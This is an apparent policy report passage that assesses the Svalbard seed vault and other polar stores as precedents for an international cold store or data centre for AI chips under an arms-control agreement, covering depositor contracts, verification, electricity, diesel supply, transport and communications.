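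Norway owns the vault outright. Its Ministry of Agriculture and Food runs it in partnership with NordGen (the successor to the Nordic Gene Bank) and the Crop Trust (an international organisation that finances seed collections). NordGen deals with depositors and handles the boxes. The Crop Trust pays part of the costs and helps poorer genebanks prepare their seeds. Statsbygg, the Norwegian state's property agency, maintains the building and monitors it from an office in Longyearbyen.

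The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food has more power than the other two partners. It is the vault's legal body and has overall responsibility for its management, security and funding, according to the ministry's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). The partnership rests on a ten-year agreement that took effect on 1 July 2017, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*, so it will expire in mid-2027 unless the partners renew it. The depositors' contracts are with the ministry and would not lapse with the partnership agreement.

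An International Advisory Panel of seven people, mostly from genebanks and agricultural agencies, meets at least every other year. It inspected the vault in February 2025 and called the handling and storage of the boxes "exemplary". The panel can only advise, and its secretary is NordGen, whose work it reviews.

### From a genebank to a shelf on Svalbard

A genebank that wants to use the vault first signs the standard agreement, which NordGen countersigns on behalf of the ministry. The genebank must already have a duplicate of its seeds in another suitable genebank, so the sample on Svalbard is at least the third copy. It must also make the material available to others for conservation and use.

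The genebank dries the seeds, usually at least 300 to 500 per sample, and seals them in foil packets. It puts the packets and a list of the contents in a box of up to 60 by 40 by 28 centimetres, and sends NordGen an electronic version of the list at least three weeks before shipping. Most boxes travel by air through Oslo. At Longyearbyen airport, security staff X-ray them to check that they contain only seeds. NordGen's staff then put the boxes on the shelves and publish basic details of each sample in an online database, the Seed Portal.

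The vault normally opens for deposits three times a year, and nobody works there permanently. Only NordGen's staff may handle the boxes. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation* describes the storage rules as "black box conditions". Under these rules, the custodian never opens a deposit, and only the depositor can withdraw it.

### What the depositor agreement promises

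The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement between the Depositor and the Royal Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture* (2021) is only a few pages long, plus an annex on packing. Its main terms are these:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | A deposit has no effect on property rights in the seeds |
| Opening | Boxes stay sealed unless the depositor agrees otherwise |
| Withdrawal | The depositor may ask for its boxes at any time; the ministry has up to a year to return them, and the depositor pays |
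| Duration | Ten years, with automatic renewal for ten more unless either side gives six months' notice |
| Termination by Norway | Possible if the depositor breaks the terms, or on one year's notice if Norwegian policy on the vault changes; Norway pays for the return |
| Liability | Norway is liable only for malfeasance or negligence, up to the cost of packing and shipping new samples |
| Disputes | Arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce |
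| Applicable law | Norwegian law; the agreement creates no rights or obligations under international law |

Under the termination clause, a new Norwegian government that no longer wanted to be involved with the vault could change its policy and send every box home after a year, without accusing any depositor of wrongdoing. That is tolerable for a genebank, which has other copies and would get its seeds back at Norway's expense. The same terms would be a weak basis for an arms control agreement whose store had to outlast several Norwegian elections.

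The last clause in the table also matters more for chips than for seeds. Many depositors are public institutes, but if Norway broke its promise to one of them, it would breach a contract, not a treaty. Unlike the Svalbard Treaty, the contract gives depositors a tribunal they can use without first getting Norway's agreement to a hearing. A Norwegian court would still have to enforce any award against the ministry, and the cap on liability would keep the award small. On these terms, a company whose processors were ruined through Norwegian negligence would recover the cost of packing and posting replacements, but not of buying them.

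Norway's promise not to open the boxes binds the ministry as custodian, but not the rest of the Norwegian state. If customs officers or other authorities open a box for inspection, the agreement requires the ministry to tell the depositor.

The right of withdrawal would cause the most trouble in a chip store. A genebank can take back its seeds at any time without giving a reason, because the vault is meant to serve as its backup. If chip owners had the same right, a country preparing a breakout could ask Norway to return its processors. Norway has up to a year to return a deposit but may do so sooner, so the other countries would have no guaranteed warning time. A chip store would need the opposite rule, under which a deposit is released only after the other parties agree.

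### The treaty behind the vault

The vault's international framework comes from the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, under which countries share crop seeds and the benefits of using them. Discussions of a global store on Svalbard, which had gone on through the 1990s, revived after the treaty came into force in 2004. According to *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the treaty's Governing Body endorsed the vault in 2007 and receives a report from Norway every two years. The Governing Body's chairperson also chairs the vault's advisory panel. The vault accepts only seeds that are available under the treaty's sharing rules or that originated in the depositor's own country.

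The Svalbard Treaty has much less to do with it. Heritage Futures' short essay *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* attributes part of the site's appeal to the treaty's ban on military installations and to Norwegian neutrality. The ban may well reassure depositors, but Norway is a NATO member and no longer neutral. The treaty doesn't entitle anyone to a place in the vault or to the return of a box. A depositor from a treaty state has the same general protections as any foreign business on the islands, such as compensation for expropriation.

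The vault depends little on the Svalbard Treaty, as Taiwan's deposits show. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but the Taiwan Agricultural Research Institute had 10,993 samples in the vault at the end of 2025, under the same standard agreement as every other depositor.

Governments first agreed on how to share seeds, and Norway then built a store that served the agreement. No such agreement exists for AI chips, and building a vault would not create one.

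### What it holds and what it costs

In November 2026 the Svalbard Global Seed Vault listed 1,417,799 samples from 135 depositors, covering 6,587 species. International research centres own more than half of the samples. The largest national depositor is an American government genebank with 156,950 samples at the end of 2025. On the same date, Russia's Vavilov Institute had 6,082 and a Ukrainian institute had 2,782. South Korea's main genebank had 42,272 and an academy in Pyongyang had 5,700. NordGen's list of depositors includes no institution from mainland China.

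The Russian and Ukrainian institutes remain depositors despite the war. In October 2026 Ukraine deposited 773 samples, including buckwheat, its first deposit since the Russian invasion of 2022 (Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026)). Enemies can evidently use the same Norwegian store during a war, and they have little reason not to, because Ukrainian seeds stored there do Russia no harm. AI chips differ from seeds in that a country would be reassured by its enemy's chips being in the store only as long as they stayed there.

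Storage is free for depositors. NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts construction at about €8.3 million, a later upgrade at €20 million and annual running costs at about €1 million, or roughly 70 cents per sample. NordGen's own work on the vault cost 3.78 million Swedish kronor in 2025, about €350,000. The ministry contributed 1.73 million kronor of this, the Crop Trust 1.57 million and NordGen 0.11 million, and a reserve covered the rest. The ministry also pays for the building through Statsbygg.

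These sums are small for a state, so Norway can offer the service free and gain influence and goodwill in return. The building and its upgrade together cost around one per cent of Epoch AI's $3.5 billion estimate for the data centre at Narvik. A cold store for chips might cost no more to build than the seed vault, but the chips would be valuable enough that insurance and guards would be a large part of the budget.

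### Syria, a wet tunnel and the critics

The vault passed its main test during the Syrian civil war. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had its headquarters and genebank near Aleppo and sent duplicates of its seeds to Svalbard from 2008 to 2014. When the fighting made its work there impossible, ICARDA asked for the seeds back. In September 2015 the vault returned 38,073 samples to ICARDA's units in Morocco and Lebanon, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *10 year technical and financial report 2007* (2017). Withdrawals in 2017 and 2019 brought the total to about 116,000.

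ICARDA grew new plants from the seeds and sent fresh duplicates to Svalbard. At the end of 2025 it had 124,658 samples there, and Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* notes that ICARDA can now use the collection to re-establish its genebank in Syria. Other depositors have rarely withdrawn seeds. NordGen withdrew three samples in 2014 and a Swiss genebank withdrew seven in 2019, both to grow new stock.

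The episode shows that the withdrawal clause works and that Norway will send a deposit to a country other than the one it came from. The owner was an international organisation that clearly still existed, and nobody seems to have disputed its title. Returning chips could be harder if two governments each claimed to represent the state that deposited them, or if a government nationalised the company that owned them. The agreement allows a return to the depositor or its "successor in title", but the ministry would have to decide who that was.

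The vault's best-known problem has been water in its entrance tunnel. Meltwater and rain leaked in during the first years, and Statsbygg had pumps to remove it. In October 2016 heavy rain brought in more water than ever before. It did not affect the seed chambers, but the leak led the Norwegian government to pay for a watertight tunnel, which builders completed in 2019 along with new cooling machinery and security systems. They also moved heat sources out of the tunnel and dug drainage ditches outside. Norway had put the vault in permafrost partly so that it would need little upkeep, but within a decade it needed an upgrade that cost more than twice as much as the original building. The depositors paid nothing towards the upgrade, which counts strongly in Norway's favour as a custodian.

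Critics of the vault mostly object to its governance. In *Pro-GMO multinationals indirectly manage the Svalbard seed bank*, an article for the French campaigning outlet Inf'OGM, Meshaka (2024) points out that the Crop Trust's donors include the seed and chemical companies Syngenta, Bayer and DuPont Pioneer, while the farmers whose communities developed many of the crops have no direct representation. Meshaka fears that the companies could use their influence to gain access to the seeds, or to genetic data on which they could base patents.

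The fear about access looks exaggerated, at least for the vault itself. The Crop Trust cannot open a box or order its release, and companies that want the seeds can approach the genebanks that hold the originals. The complaint about representation is stronger. The vault's contracts protect the institution that deposits a seed, and a farmer whose grandparents bred the variety is not a party to them. The seven-member advisory panel in 2025 included someone from Graminor, a Norwegian plant-breeding company, but nobody from a farmers' union. A chip store would invite the same criticism if Nvidia or the big cloud companies helped pay for it, since countries without their own chips might wonder whose interests the custodian served.

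### Ice cores at Concordia

The Ice Memory Foundation opened an international store for ice cores in Antarctica on 14 January 2026, in a cave at Concordia, a French-Italian station high on the ice sheet. French, Italian and Swiss research institutions founded the Ice Memory project to preserve ice from mountain glaciers before the glaciers melt. The ice contains traces of past atmospheres, which future scientists may be able to study with better instruments.

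The store is a cave 35 metres long and 5 metres high and wide, dug into compact snow with its floor about 9 metres below the surface. It has no foundations, building materials or refrigeration, and stays near −52°C all year. The first deposit was 1.7 tonnes of ice from two Alpine sites, Mont Blanc and the Grand Combin (Ice Memory Foundation (2026)). The foundation expects dozens more cores from the Andes, the Caucasus and elsewhere.

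The Ice Memory Foundation attaches great importance to the Antarctic Treaty parties' approval of its plan to store ice cores in Antarctica. The foundation's *Storage of the Ice Memory heritage ice cores in Antarctica officially approved* describes six years of advocacy that ended at the parties' annual meeting in Kochi, India, in May 2024, and states that the plan needed a full consensus of the 57 parties. The law probably required much less, because the project had an Initial Environmental Evaluation, which the Madrid Protocol leaves to national procedures, and only the Consultative Parties take part in the meeting's decisions. The founders seem to have wanted political backing, more than a permit, for a store that should last for centuries.

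If so, Ice Memory's experience is discouraging for a chip store. The project had a strong scientific purpose, a small environmental footprint and no obvious opponents, and it still took six years to win the parties' support. A chip store might also have a small footprint if it stayed cold and modest, but it would have neither of the other advantages.

The foundation promises that no single nation or institution will own the ice cores in the cave and that researchers will get access on scientific criteria alone. Its chair, Thomas Stocker, wants the world to manage them as a "global common". Ice is already stored there, but no one has settled the rules for managing it or who may take it out. The foundation expects an international governance framework to emerge over the coming decade. That delay matters little for cores that nobody needs soon, but a chip store would need rules on release before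 any chips arrived.

Each depositor in the Svalbard seed vault keeps full title to its seeds and full control over them, while the Ice Memory cores at Concordia are supposed to end up with no sole owner. A chip store would need an arrangement between the two, in which the owner keeps title but cannot remove the chips on its own.

Ice Memory Foundation's *Preserving in Antarctica* wrongly describes the land at Concordia station as unclaimed. The station stands at about 123° east, well inside the sector Australia claims, though Australia has not used its claim to obstruct the storage of ice cores there. The page also presents the site as free of the risks of geopolitical instability. The snow would stay cold whatever governments did, but anyone who wanted a core would depend on France and Italy, which operate the station, to reach it.

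### The Arctic World Archive

The Arctic World Archive, on Svalbard, is a commercial data store. Piql, a Norwegian technology company, opened it in 2017 with the state-owned mining company Store Norske, in the disused mine where the Nordic Gene Bank had kept its seeds. Customers pay Piql to write their files onto reels of photographic film, which need no electricity and should remain readable for centuries. National archives and museums have deposited records there. In 2020 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code, stored about 21 terabytes of public software in the archive on 186 reels. According to AgroSpectrum, the archive now also holds records and legal texts on the stewardship of crop resources.

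Piql, the archive's custodian, is a company, so customers rely on a commercial contract and on Piql's continued existence. No inter-governmental treaty endorses the archive, and no advisory panel of depositors oversees it. The archive is therefore more like a bank's safe-deposit room than the seed vault is, and a weaker precedent for a store that governments would have to trust.

A trained AI model would fit easily into a polar archive. One with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, far less than GitHub's deposit. Governments could keep a sealed copy of a model on film as evidence of what a company had built. But storing a copy would not stop the company from running the original, and any limit on AI that works through chips depends on taking the chips themselves out of use.

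### Copies and originals

The vault holds duplicates. A genebank that sends 500 seeds to Svalbard gives up almost nothing, because it can keep using the seeds it has at home, and it gains a backup. That is why the vault could grow to 1.4 million samples without compelling anyone to contribute. Chips in a cold store would be originals that their owners couldn't use while they were stored, so few companies would volunteer them.

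The purpose of storage is different too. A genebank deposits seeds as a backup in case it loses its own. Under an AI agreement, a country would deposit chips to reassure its rivals, and it would care less about the safety of its own chips than about whether everyone else's were still in storage. The seed vault's rules contain almost nothing about this, because no genebank needs another genebank's seeds to stay in the vault.

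Seeds are also a poor target for thieves, because the vault holds duplicates and genebanks must make the originals available for research and breeding. Even so, a confidential report by the Norwegian defence estates agency in 2012 led to better locks and surveillance, and no visitors have gone inside since 2018. The building still has no permanent staff.

Chips would attract thieves who have no interest in seeds. At mid-2025 prices, an H100 costs about $31,000. The plug-in card version measures roughly 27 by 11 by 4 centimetres, so a box of the vault's standard size could hold 16 with plenty of padding. One stolen box would be worth about half a million dollars and would contain as many chips as the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside declared facilities. A state that took the whole store would gain far more, and it could use the chips itself. An unstaffed building with cameras and a small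 police force nearby would not be enough to protect them.

### Cold, electricity and age

Seeds are stored near the poles mainly because they need cold. If the power failed, the vault's chambers would slowly warm from −18°C towards the temperature of the surrounding rock, but the seeds would stay frozen. The ice cores at Concordia need no power.

Switched-off chips don't need permafrost and would keep just as well in a dry warehouse in a temperate country. Manufacturers typically rate electronics for storage down to about −40°C, so an unheated cave at Concordia would be too cold. On Svalbard the greater danger would be moisture. Water that is harmless in an entrance tunnel can ruin a circuit board, and condensation forms on chips moved from a freezing room into warm air. Dehumidifiers, cameras and alarms would still use much less electricity than a freezer. A site that ran the chips would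 need constant power, so the seed vault could not serve as a model for it.

Seeds and chips differ most in how they age. Well-dried seeds of the most long-lived species can survive for centuries at −18°C, though others die sooner, and the agreement asks for seeds that should last at least ten years. NordGen has begun a hundred-year experiment on how long seeds survive, and will test seeds from several crops every ten years from 2030. When stored seeds weaken, the depositing genebank grows new ones and sends a replacement. A wheat variety that arrived in 2008 is as useful to a breeder now as it was then, and more useful if it has disappeared elsewhere.

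A sealed chip may also work perfectly after ten years, but it will make up a much smaller share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5 times a year. If the world's total stock of computing power grew at that rate, a cold store that started with 10 per cent of it would have 4 per cent after one year, 1.6 per cent after two and about 0.6 per cent after three.

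Owners would strongly object to their stored chips losing relative weight as new ones were made, and they would have good reason to refuse to deposit any or to demand compensation. But the loss would make the store more secure, because a host that seized the chips after three years would get hardware that made little difference to the balance of power. In the year that the seed agreement allows for a return, a depositor's chips would lose 60 per cent of their relative weight. Without a cap on production, a cold store would have to take in new chips continually to stay relevant.

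A treaty that capped the world's stock of chips would prevent most of this decline. If no one could add computing power, the store's share would stay at 10 per cent. It might even rise slowly, because chips wear out in daily use but hardly at all in sealed storage. New chips would be scarce, so old ones would hold or gain value. Owners would be more willing to store their chips, since they would lose less by waiting, but they would also still be tempted to take them back. If the cap allowed owners to replace old chips with more efficient ones of the same total power, stored chips would lose some value because they cost more to run, but they would still provide their full computing power in a breakout.

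Better algorithms would also make stored chips more capable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a chip sealed for three years could do what 27 such chips could have done when it went in. If chip production were uncapped, rivals' growing stocks would partly offset this, because rivals could run the same algorithms on more hardware. If production were capped but research were not, the same stored chips would become more dangerous each year.

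### What a sealed box can prove

The vault's operators mostly trust depositors about what is in the boxes. The airport X-ray can reveal a bomb, but it cannot show whether a packet contains the wheat variety on the label or whether the seeds are alive. For that, NordGen relies on the depositor's list and on the home genebank's tests of seeds from the same lot. The advisory panel could inspect the shelves and routines in 2025, but it could not confirm the contents of unopened boxes.

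Mistakes occasionally come to light. A 2023 review found that 12 samples NordGen itself had registered as deposits were not in their boxes. In 2025 a box from an Indian research centre broke in transit, and after the courier moved the packets to another container, four samples were missing, which the centre will replace. Neither case mattered much, because a genebank that deposits the wrong seeds, or too few, harms only itself and so has no motive to cheat.

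A country depositing chips would have a strong motive to cheat. It could send faulty boards or convincing fakes, get credit for disarming and keep its working processors at home. An X-ray would show a circuit board whether or not it worked. Inspectors would have to count and seal the chips, and also switch on at least a sample on arrival to check that they ran at full speed. Black-box terms could apply only after that.

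Chip owners might accept inspection of their stored boxes more easily than the secrecy of AI companies suggests. The working memory beside an AI chip loses its contents when the power goes off, so an inspector who opened a box of stored processors would learn almost nothing about the models that had run on them. Seed owners would also lose little through inspection, but nobody needs to ask them to allow it. Black-box terms, under which only the depositor may open a box, would not work at a site where the chips are running, because inspectors there have to check what the chips are computing.

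A chip store could usefully copy the seed vault's test boxes. Depositors at the vault may put extra samples in separate boxes, which NordGen returns to them for germination tests while the main deposit stays sealed. A chip store could set aside a few boxes, chosen at random by inspectors when the deposit arrives, and run the chips in them every year or two. The owners would learn whether their hardware was surviving, and the other parties would have some evidence that the chips deposited were real.

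## Electricity, transport and communications

AI chips in use need constant electricity, unlike the Svalbard seed vault, which permafrost would keep frozen through a long power cut. Longyearbyen and McMurdo, the largest settlements in Svalbard and Antarctica, generate most of their electricity from diesel delivered by ship. A site running thousands of chips would need its own power station and much more fuel than either settlement now receives. A store of switched-off chips would need very little power, but its users would still have to get chips and inspectors there.

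### How much power the chips would need

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a formula for the peak demand of a group of AI chips:

rated power of one chip × number of chips × 1.82 × 1.14

The server version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying this by 1.82 to cover the other parts of the servers and the network between them, and by 1.14 to cover cooling and other losses in the building, gives about 1,450 watts per chip. The factor of 1.14 is the American average for specialised AI data centres in 2023.

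Real demand may be a little lower. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes an experiment in which a server with eight H100s trained image and language models. It drew at most 8.4 kilowatts, 18 per cent below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. With the same allowance for cooling, that comes to about 1,200 watts per chip. A figure of 1,400 watts lies between the two estimates and gives:

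10,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 14 MW

100,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

Neither site would be large by the AI industry's standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. That is roughly eight times what 100,000 H100s would use before cooling.

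Even the smaller site would need a huge amount of electricity for a polar settlement. McMurdo has four diesel engines of up to 1.5 megawatts each and one of 1.3, according to *Full power*, an Antarctic Sun article on the completion of the station's new power plant in the 2010–11 season. Together they could produce 7.3 megawatts, about half of what 10,000 H100s need, and the station already uses them for its own supply.

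Longyearbyen's only electricity supplier, Svalbard Energi, sold 35 gigawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 4 megawatts. That figure comes from Store Norske's *Frivillig melding om foretakssammenslutning* (2025), a notice to the Norwegian competition authority about buying the utility for one krone. The state owns Store Norske, so the Norwegian government now controls the town's electricity as well as its police. Svalbard Energi plans to open a new power station in 2028 or 2029 with two diesel engines of 6.5 megawatts each, according to its March 2026 planning document, *Forhåndsmelding om utredningsprogram*. If both engines ran at full power and none of it went to the town, they could power about 9,300 H100s.

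Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Epoch AI's projection for Microsoft's site at Narvik implies about 350 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling. Colossus 2, an American data centre that Epoch AI puts at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, needs around 860 watts per H100-equivalent. At Narvik's efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4 megawatts with cooling, about as much electricity as Longyearbyen uses, and 100,000 would need 40 megawatts. However, an agreement to collect existing chips would bring in many older, less efficient ones.

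### How much diesel that would take

A site that drew 14 megawatts all year would use about 123 gigawatt-hours (14 megawatts × 8,760 hours). A good diesel engine produces about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, so powering the site with diesel would take about 31 million litres a year.

| Place | Electricity per year | Diesel per year |
|---|---|---|
| Site with 10,000 H100s | 123 GWh | 31 million litres |
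| Site with 100,000 H100s | 1,230 GWh | 307 million litres |
| Longyearbyen | 35 GWh, plus 65 GWh of heat | 12 to 13 million litres |
| McMurdo | at most 64 GWh from its engines | about 9.5 million litres, for all uses |

The figures for the chip sites are upper limits. Epoch AI notes that AI data centres typically use an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, because some chips are idle or need maintenance. The smaller site might therefore burn 18 to 25 million litres, still more than Longyearbyen uses and about twice as much as McMurdo.

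In January 2026 a tanker delivered nearly 5 million gallons (19 million litres) of diesel to McMurdo Station, along with aviation fuel and petrol, according to *MSC Chartered Ship Completes Fuel Delivery for Operation Deep Freeze 2026* (Cannon, 2026). The delivery was meant to last two years. The U.S. Coast Guard said the ship was the largest tanker ever to reach the station. A site with 100,000 H100s would need sixteen diesel deliveries of that size every year, and enough tanks to store the fuel.

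The forecast of 12 to 13 million litres for Longyearbyen covers both power and heating. It appears in *Kvalitetssikring av forsyningssikkerhet, dieselpris og effekt på gebyrer*, an independent review for Svalbard Energi by Bekkevold, Guldbrandsen and colleagues (2023). The town planned to keep at least 2,500 cubic metres of diesel in stock, enough for about 50 days of heavy use. A 14-megawatt chip site alone would burn that much in 30 days. The planned power station will have three tanks of 5,550 cubic metres each. Together they would supply the same site for about 200 days, or a 140-megawatt site for about 20 days.

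A year's fuel would be expensive, but would cost much less than the chips. Bekkevold and colleagues expected diesel delivered to Svalbard to cost 7.75 kroner a litre in 2026. At that price, 31 million litres would cost about 240 million kroner, or $25 million, a year. Svalbard Energi already spends more than 100 million kroner a year on diesel. By comparison, 10,000 H100s cost around $310 million in mid-2025. In Bekkevold and colleagues' worst case, diesel reached 16 kroner a litre, and High North News' *Svalbard* reports that the war in Iran pushed up Longyearbyen's fuel costs in March 2026.

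The chips' users would include rival powers, and they would probably worry more about relying on ships for fuel than about the price. Longyearbyen's electricity depends on sea lanes near Russia staying open. Earlier risk assessments for the town covered ice in the fjord and the loss of the supply ship *Isfjord*, but Bekkevold and colleagues criticise them for neglecting embargoes and shortages. They describe a crisis in which a military threat or a de facto blockade stops deliveries, and point out that a contract with the supplier would not help then.

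### Wind, sunlight and reactors

Wind already saves some diesel at McMurdo. Three turbines between the station and New Zealand's Scott Base can each produce up to 330 kilowatts, and The Antarctic Sun estimated that they saved the American programme 78,000 gallons (295,000 litres) of fuel in about a year. The turbines reach the end of their design life in 2030. Antarctica New Zealand plans to replace them with three larger ones, each producing almost as much energy as the present three together. With batteries, the new turbines should meet over 90 per cent of the rebuilt Scott Base's electricity demand.

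A chip site would need a much bigger wind farm. Supplying 14 megawatts would take about 35 one-megawatt turbines if they averaged 40 per cent of their maximum output, which would be good. The site would also need diesel engines or enormous batteries for calm weather. Longyearbyen's battery, one of the largest in Scandinavia, can supply the town for a little over an hour and would run 10,000 H100s for perhaps half an hour.

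Solar power is no use in winter, because the sun stays below the horizon in Longyearbyen from late October to mid-February and at the South Pole for half the year. A mixture of sources can work well for a small load. In *Feasibility of renewable energy for power generation at the South Pole*, Babinec, Baring-Gould and colleagues (2023) modelled a steady demand of 170 kilowatts supplied by solar panels, wind turbines, lithium-ion batteries and some diesel. They calculated that this system would use 95 per cent less diesel than engines alone. Because fuel is so expensive to deliver to the Pole, the system would pay for itself in about two years and save $57 million over 15 years.

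With 170 kilowatts, a site could run about 120 H100s. That could be enough for a mutually verified data centre, which would rerun only samples of the work that other sites had declared. One of McMurdo's larger engines could power around a thousand H100s. The MIRI draft calls on parties to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, so even a small site should probably have its own building instead of sharing the station's data floor.

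Nuclear power would avoid the fuel shipments. The US Navy ran a reactor at McMurdo, in Antarctica, from 1962 to 1972. Its output of about 1.8 megawatts would be enough for some 1,300 H100s. In ten years it generated about 78 gigawatt-hours, less than two-thirds of what 10,000 H100s would use in one year. The Navy closed it after inspectors found signs of a leak and feared that the metal might crack. Workers then dismantled the plant and shipped it to the United States with thousands of tonnes of contaminated rock and soil, which took until 1979.

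The Antarctic Treaty would allow another reactor if the operator took all its radioactive waste home, as the Navy did. Several companies are designing small reactors of between 1 and 20 megawatts that are meant to run for years without refuelling, and one or two of the larger ones could supply 14 megawatts. The operator would also need diesel engines for shutdowns, and the other treaty parties would assess a nuclear plant as well as a chip site. Norway has no nuclear power stations, and Longyearbyen would be an unusual place to build the first.

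### What cold air saves

Free cooling, which promoters of Arctic data centres often mention, saves little electricity because modern AI data centres already cool their chips efficiently. At Epoch AI's average power usage effectiveness of 1.14, cooling and other building losses account for about 12 per cent of a site's electricity use. If polar air eliminated those losses completely, a 14-megawatt site would save 1.7 megawatts, or nearly 4 million litres of diesel a year, but would still need 12.3 megawatts for its chips.

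Most of the saving is available further south than Svalbard. Tydal, a data centre under construction in central Norway, will have 133 megawatts of power for 121 megawatts of AI computing, according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026). The ratio of total power to computing power is about 1.10.

Longyearbyen could make better use of the chips' waste heat than of the cold. Store Norske reports that Svalbard Energi produced 65 gigawatt-hours of heat for the town in 2024, and a 14-megawatt chip site would give off nearly twice as much in a year. Piping that heat into the town's heating network could save the 3 to 4 million litres of diesel that its boilers seem to burn, but the engines powering the chips would burn eight or nine times that amount.

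Severe cold also adds costs. THEMA and Multiconsult, two consultancies that studied Svalbard's energy supply for the Norwegian government, say that designers of Longyearbyen's energy system have to plan for −40°C. Buildings cool quickly in a power cut, and frost can then damage equipment, so the town keeps an almost complete second set of engines and boilers in reserve. A working site would need similar protection for its cooling pipes, so its owners might have to pay for nearly twice the generating capacity their chips used.

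### Ships, ground and staff

The chips are fairly light. Ten thousand H100s fit into 1,250 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which is roughly 160 tonnes in total. Running them for a year would take about 26,000 tonnes of diesel. The power plant would also be much heavier than the servers, and it would have to arrive first.

Ships reach McMurdo during a few weeks of summer. In 2026 the tanker arrived on 20 January, having loaded its fuel in Greece before Christmas, and the cargo ship followed about two weeks later. The cargo ship brought a floating causeway, which replaced the usual ice pier because, according to Cannon, the cargo was so big and heavy. Large engines and transformers would probably need a causeway too. The icebreaker *Polar Star*, which opens the channel, left McMurdo Sound on 1 March (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026)). Anything that missed the ships would have to fly in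 or wait until the next January. The U.S. Antarctic Program's *McMurdo Station*, a planning document, allows for a fuel ship coming only every other year.

Longyearbyen is much easier to supply because its harbour is usually open all year and cargo ships call regularly. The ground is a bigger problem there, because permafrost is firm only while it stays frozen. Builders usually raise heated buildings on piles so that cold air can pass underneath, and they run pipes and cables above the surface. Svalbard Energi lists permafrost damage among the risks it must study before it builds the new power station. A server hall would need the same care because of the heat it produces.

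Less than one per cent of Antarctica is bare rock, and buildings elsewhere have to stand on ice, which can move or crack. The South Pole station drifts about ten metres a year with the ice sheet, and in 2016–17 Britain towed its Halley station 23 kilometres inland because a crack was spreading through the ice shelf. Many coastal stations, including McMurdo, stand on rock, but this doesn't guarantee that their buildings are stable. During the renewal of McMurdo's power and water systems, engineers found that the water plant was sinking and had to jack it up, which delayed the seven-year project by about eighteen months.

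Spare parts would be a constant concern. Engineers at McMurdo try never to bring just one of anything, and by the end of the old power plant's life they were using two of its six generators for parts. AI chips often fail under heavy use. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100s would have about 900 such faults a year. Many need only a restart, but an Antarctic site would have to stock enough replacements for the winter.

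The MIRI draft would complicate repairs further. Under Article V, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission. Scher and colleagues presumably wrote this rule to stop cheats from reporting working chips as broken. At a remote site, broken chips would accumulate under guard until an inspector came to oversee their destruction.

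Tydal employs about 50 people and expects to have about 100 jobs when the data centre is finished. It is also building 15 houses in its small municipality. A hundred extra workers would strain Longyearbyen's housing. At McMurdo, where about 150 people stay for the winter, they would increase that number by two-thirds, not counting any guards or inspectors. The station's planners want to limit its normal summer population to 850.

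### Cables and satellites

Svalbard has excellent communications for such a remote place. Two fibre-optic cables, each about 1,400 kilometres long, have connected Longyearbyen to mainland Norway since 2004. They were laid mainly to serve the satellite ground station, and could easily carry the traffic of a chip site.

One of Svalbard's two undersea communications cables failed on 7 January 2022, in deep water between 130 and 230 kilometres from Longyearbyen. Space Norway, the state-owned company that runs them, kept the islands online with the other cable and repaired the fault later that year. Norwegian police thought human activity had probably caused the damage, and journalists found that a Russian trawler had repeatedly crossed the route. The police closed the case for lack of evidence. Space Norway now plans a new cable via the island of Jan Mayen, and in 2024 it launched two satellites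 that provide broadband in the Arctic.

No submarine cable reaches Antarctica. Chile has studied a line from its southern tip to King George Island, and the US National Science Foundation has studied one to McMurdo from New Zealand or Australia. Either would have to survive icebergs that scrape the seabed near the coast. Until recently, everyone at McMurdo shared a satellite link slower than many household connections. The Starlink satellite network, which the station began testing in 2022, has improved its connection.

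A satellite link might be enough for many uses of a working site, since text needs little bandwidth. If each of 10,000 H100s wrote 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes per token, the site would send out 320 megabits a second, which several satellite terminals could handle together. Loading a new one-terabyte model at that speed would take about seven hours. Video and training across several sites would need far more capacity. The MIRI draft treats chips in separate places as one cluster if they work on a job together or if the connection between them exceeds 25 gigabits a second, about 80 times the speed of this link.

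Monitoring would also use the link. A hundred cameras at 2 megabits a second each would need 200 megabits a second, so an Antarctic site might send still pictures and store the video locally. If the connection failed, inspectors in Washington and Beijing would lose their view of the store, whether the cause was a trawler, a storm or a government preparing a breakout. Inspectors on site would help if they could still report to their capitals.

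### Reaching the site within 12 hours

The MIRI draft gives 12 hours as an example limit for reaching a site from an airport with scheduled international flights. This is a reasonable test of both Antarctica and Svalbard. The flight times below exclude connections and delays.

| Site | Airport with international flights | Time in the air | When flights operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longyearbyen | Oslo or Tromsø | 2 to 3 hours | all year |
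| King George Island | Santiago, by way of Punta Arenas | about 6 hours | mostly in summer |
| McMurdo | Christchurch | 5 to 8 hours | mostly October to February |
| South Pole | Christchurch, by way of McMurdo | 8 to 11 hours | November to mid-February |

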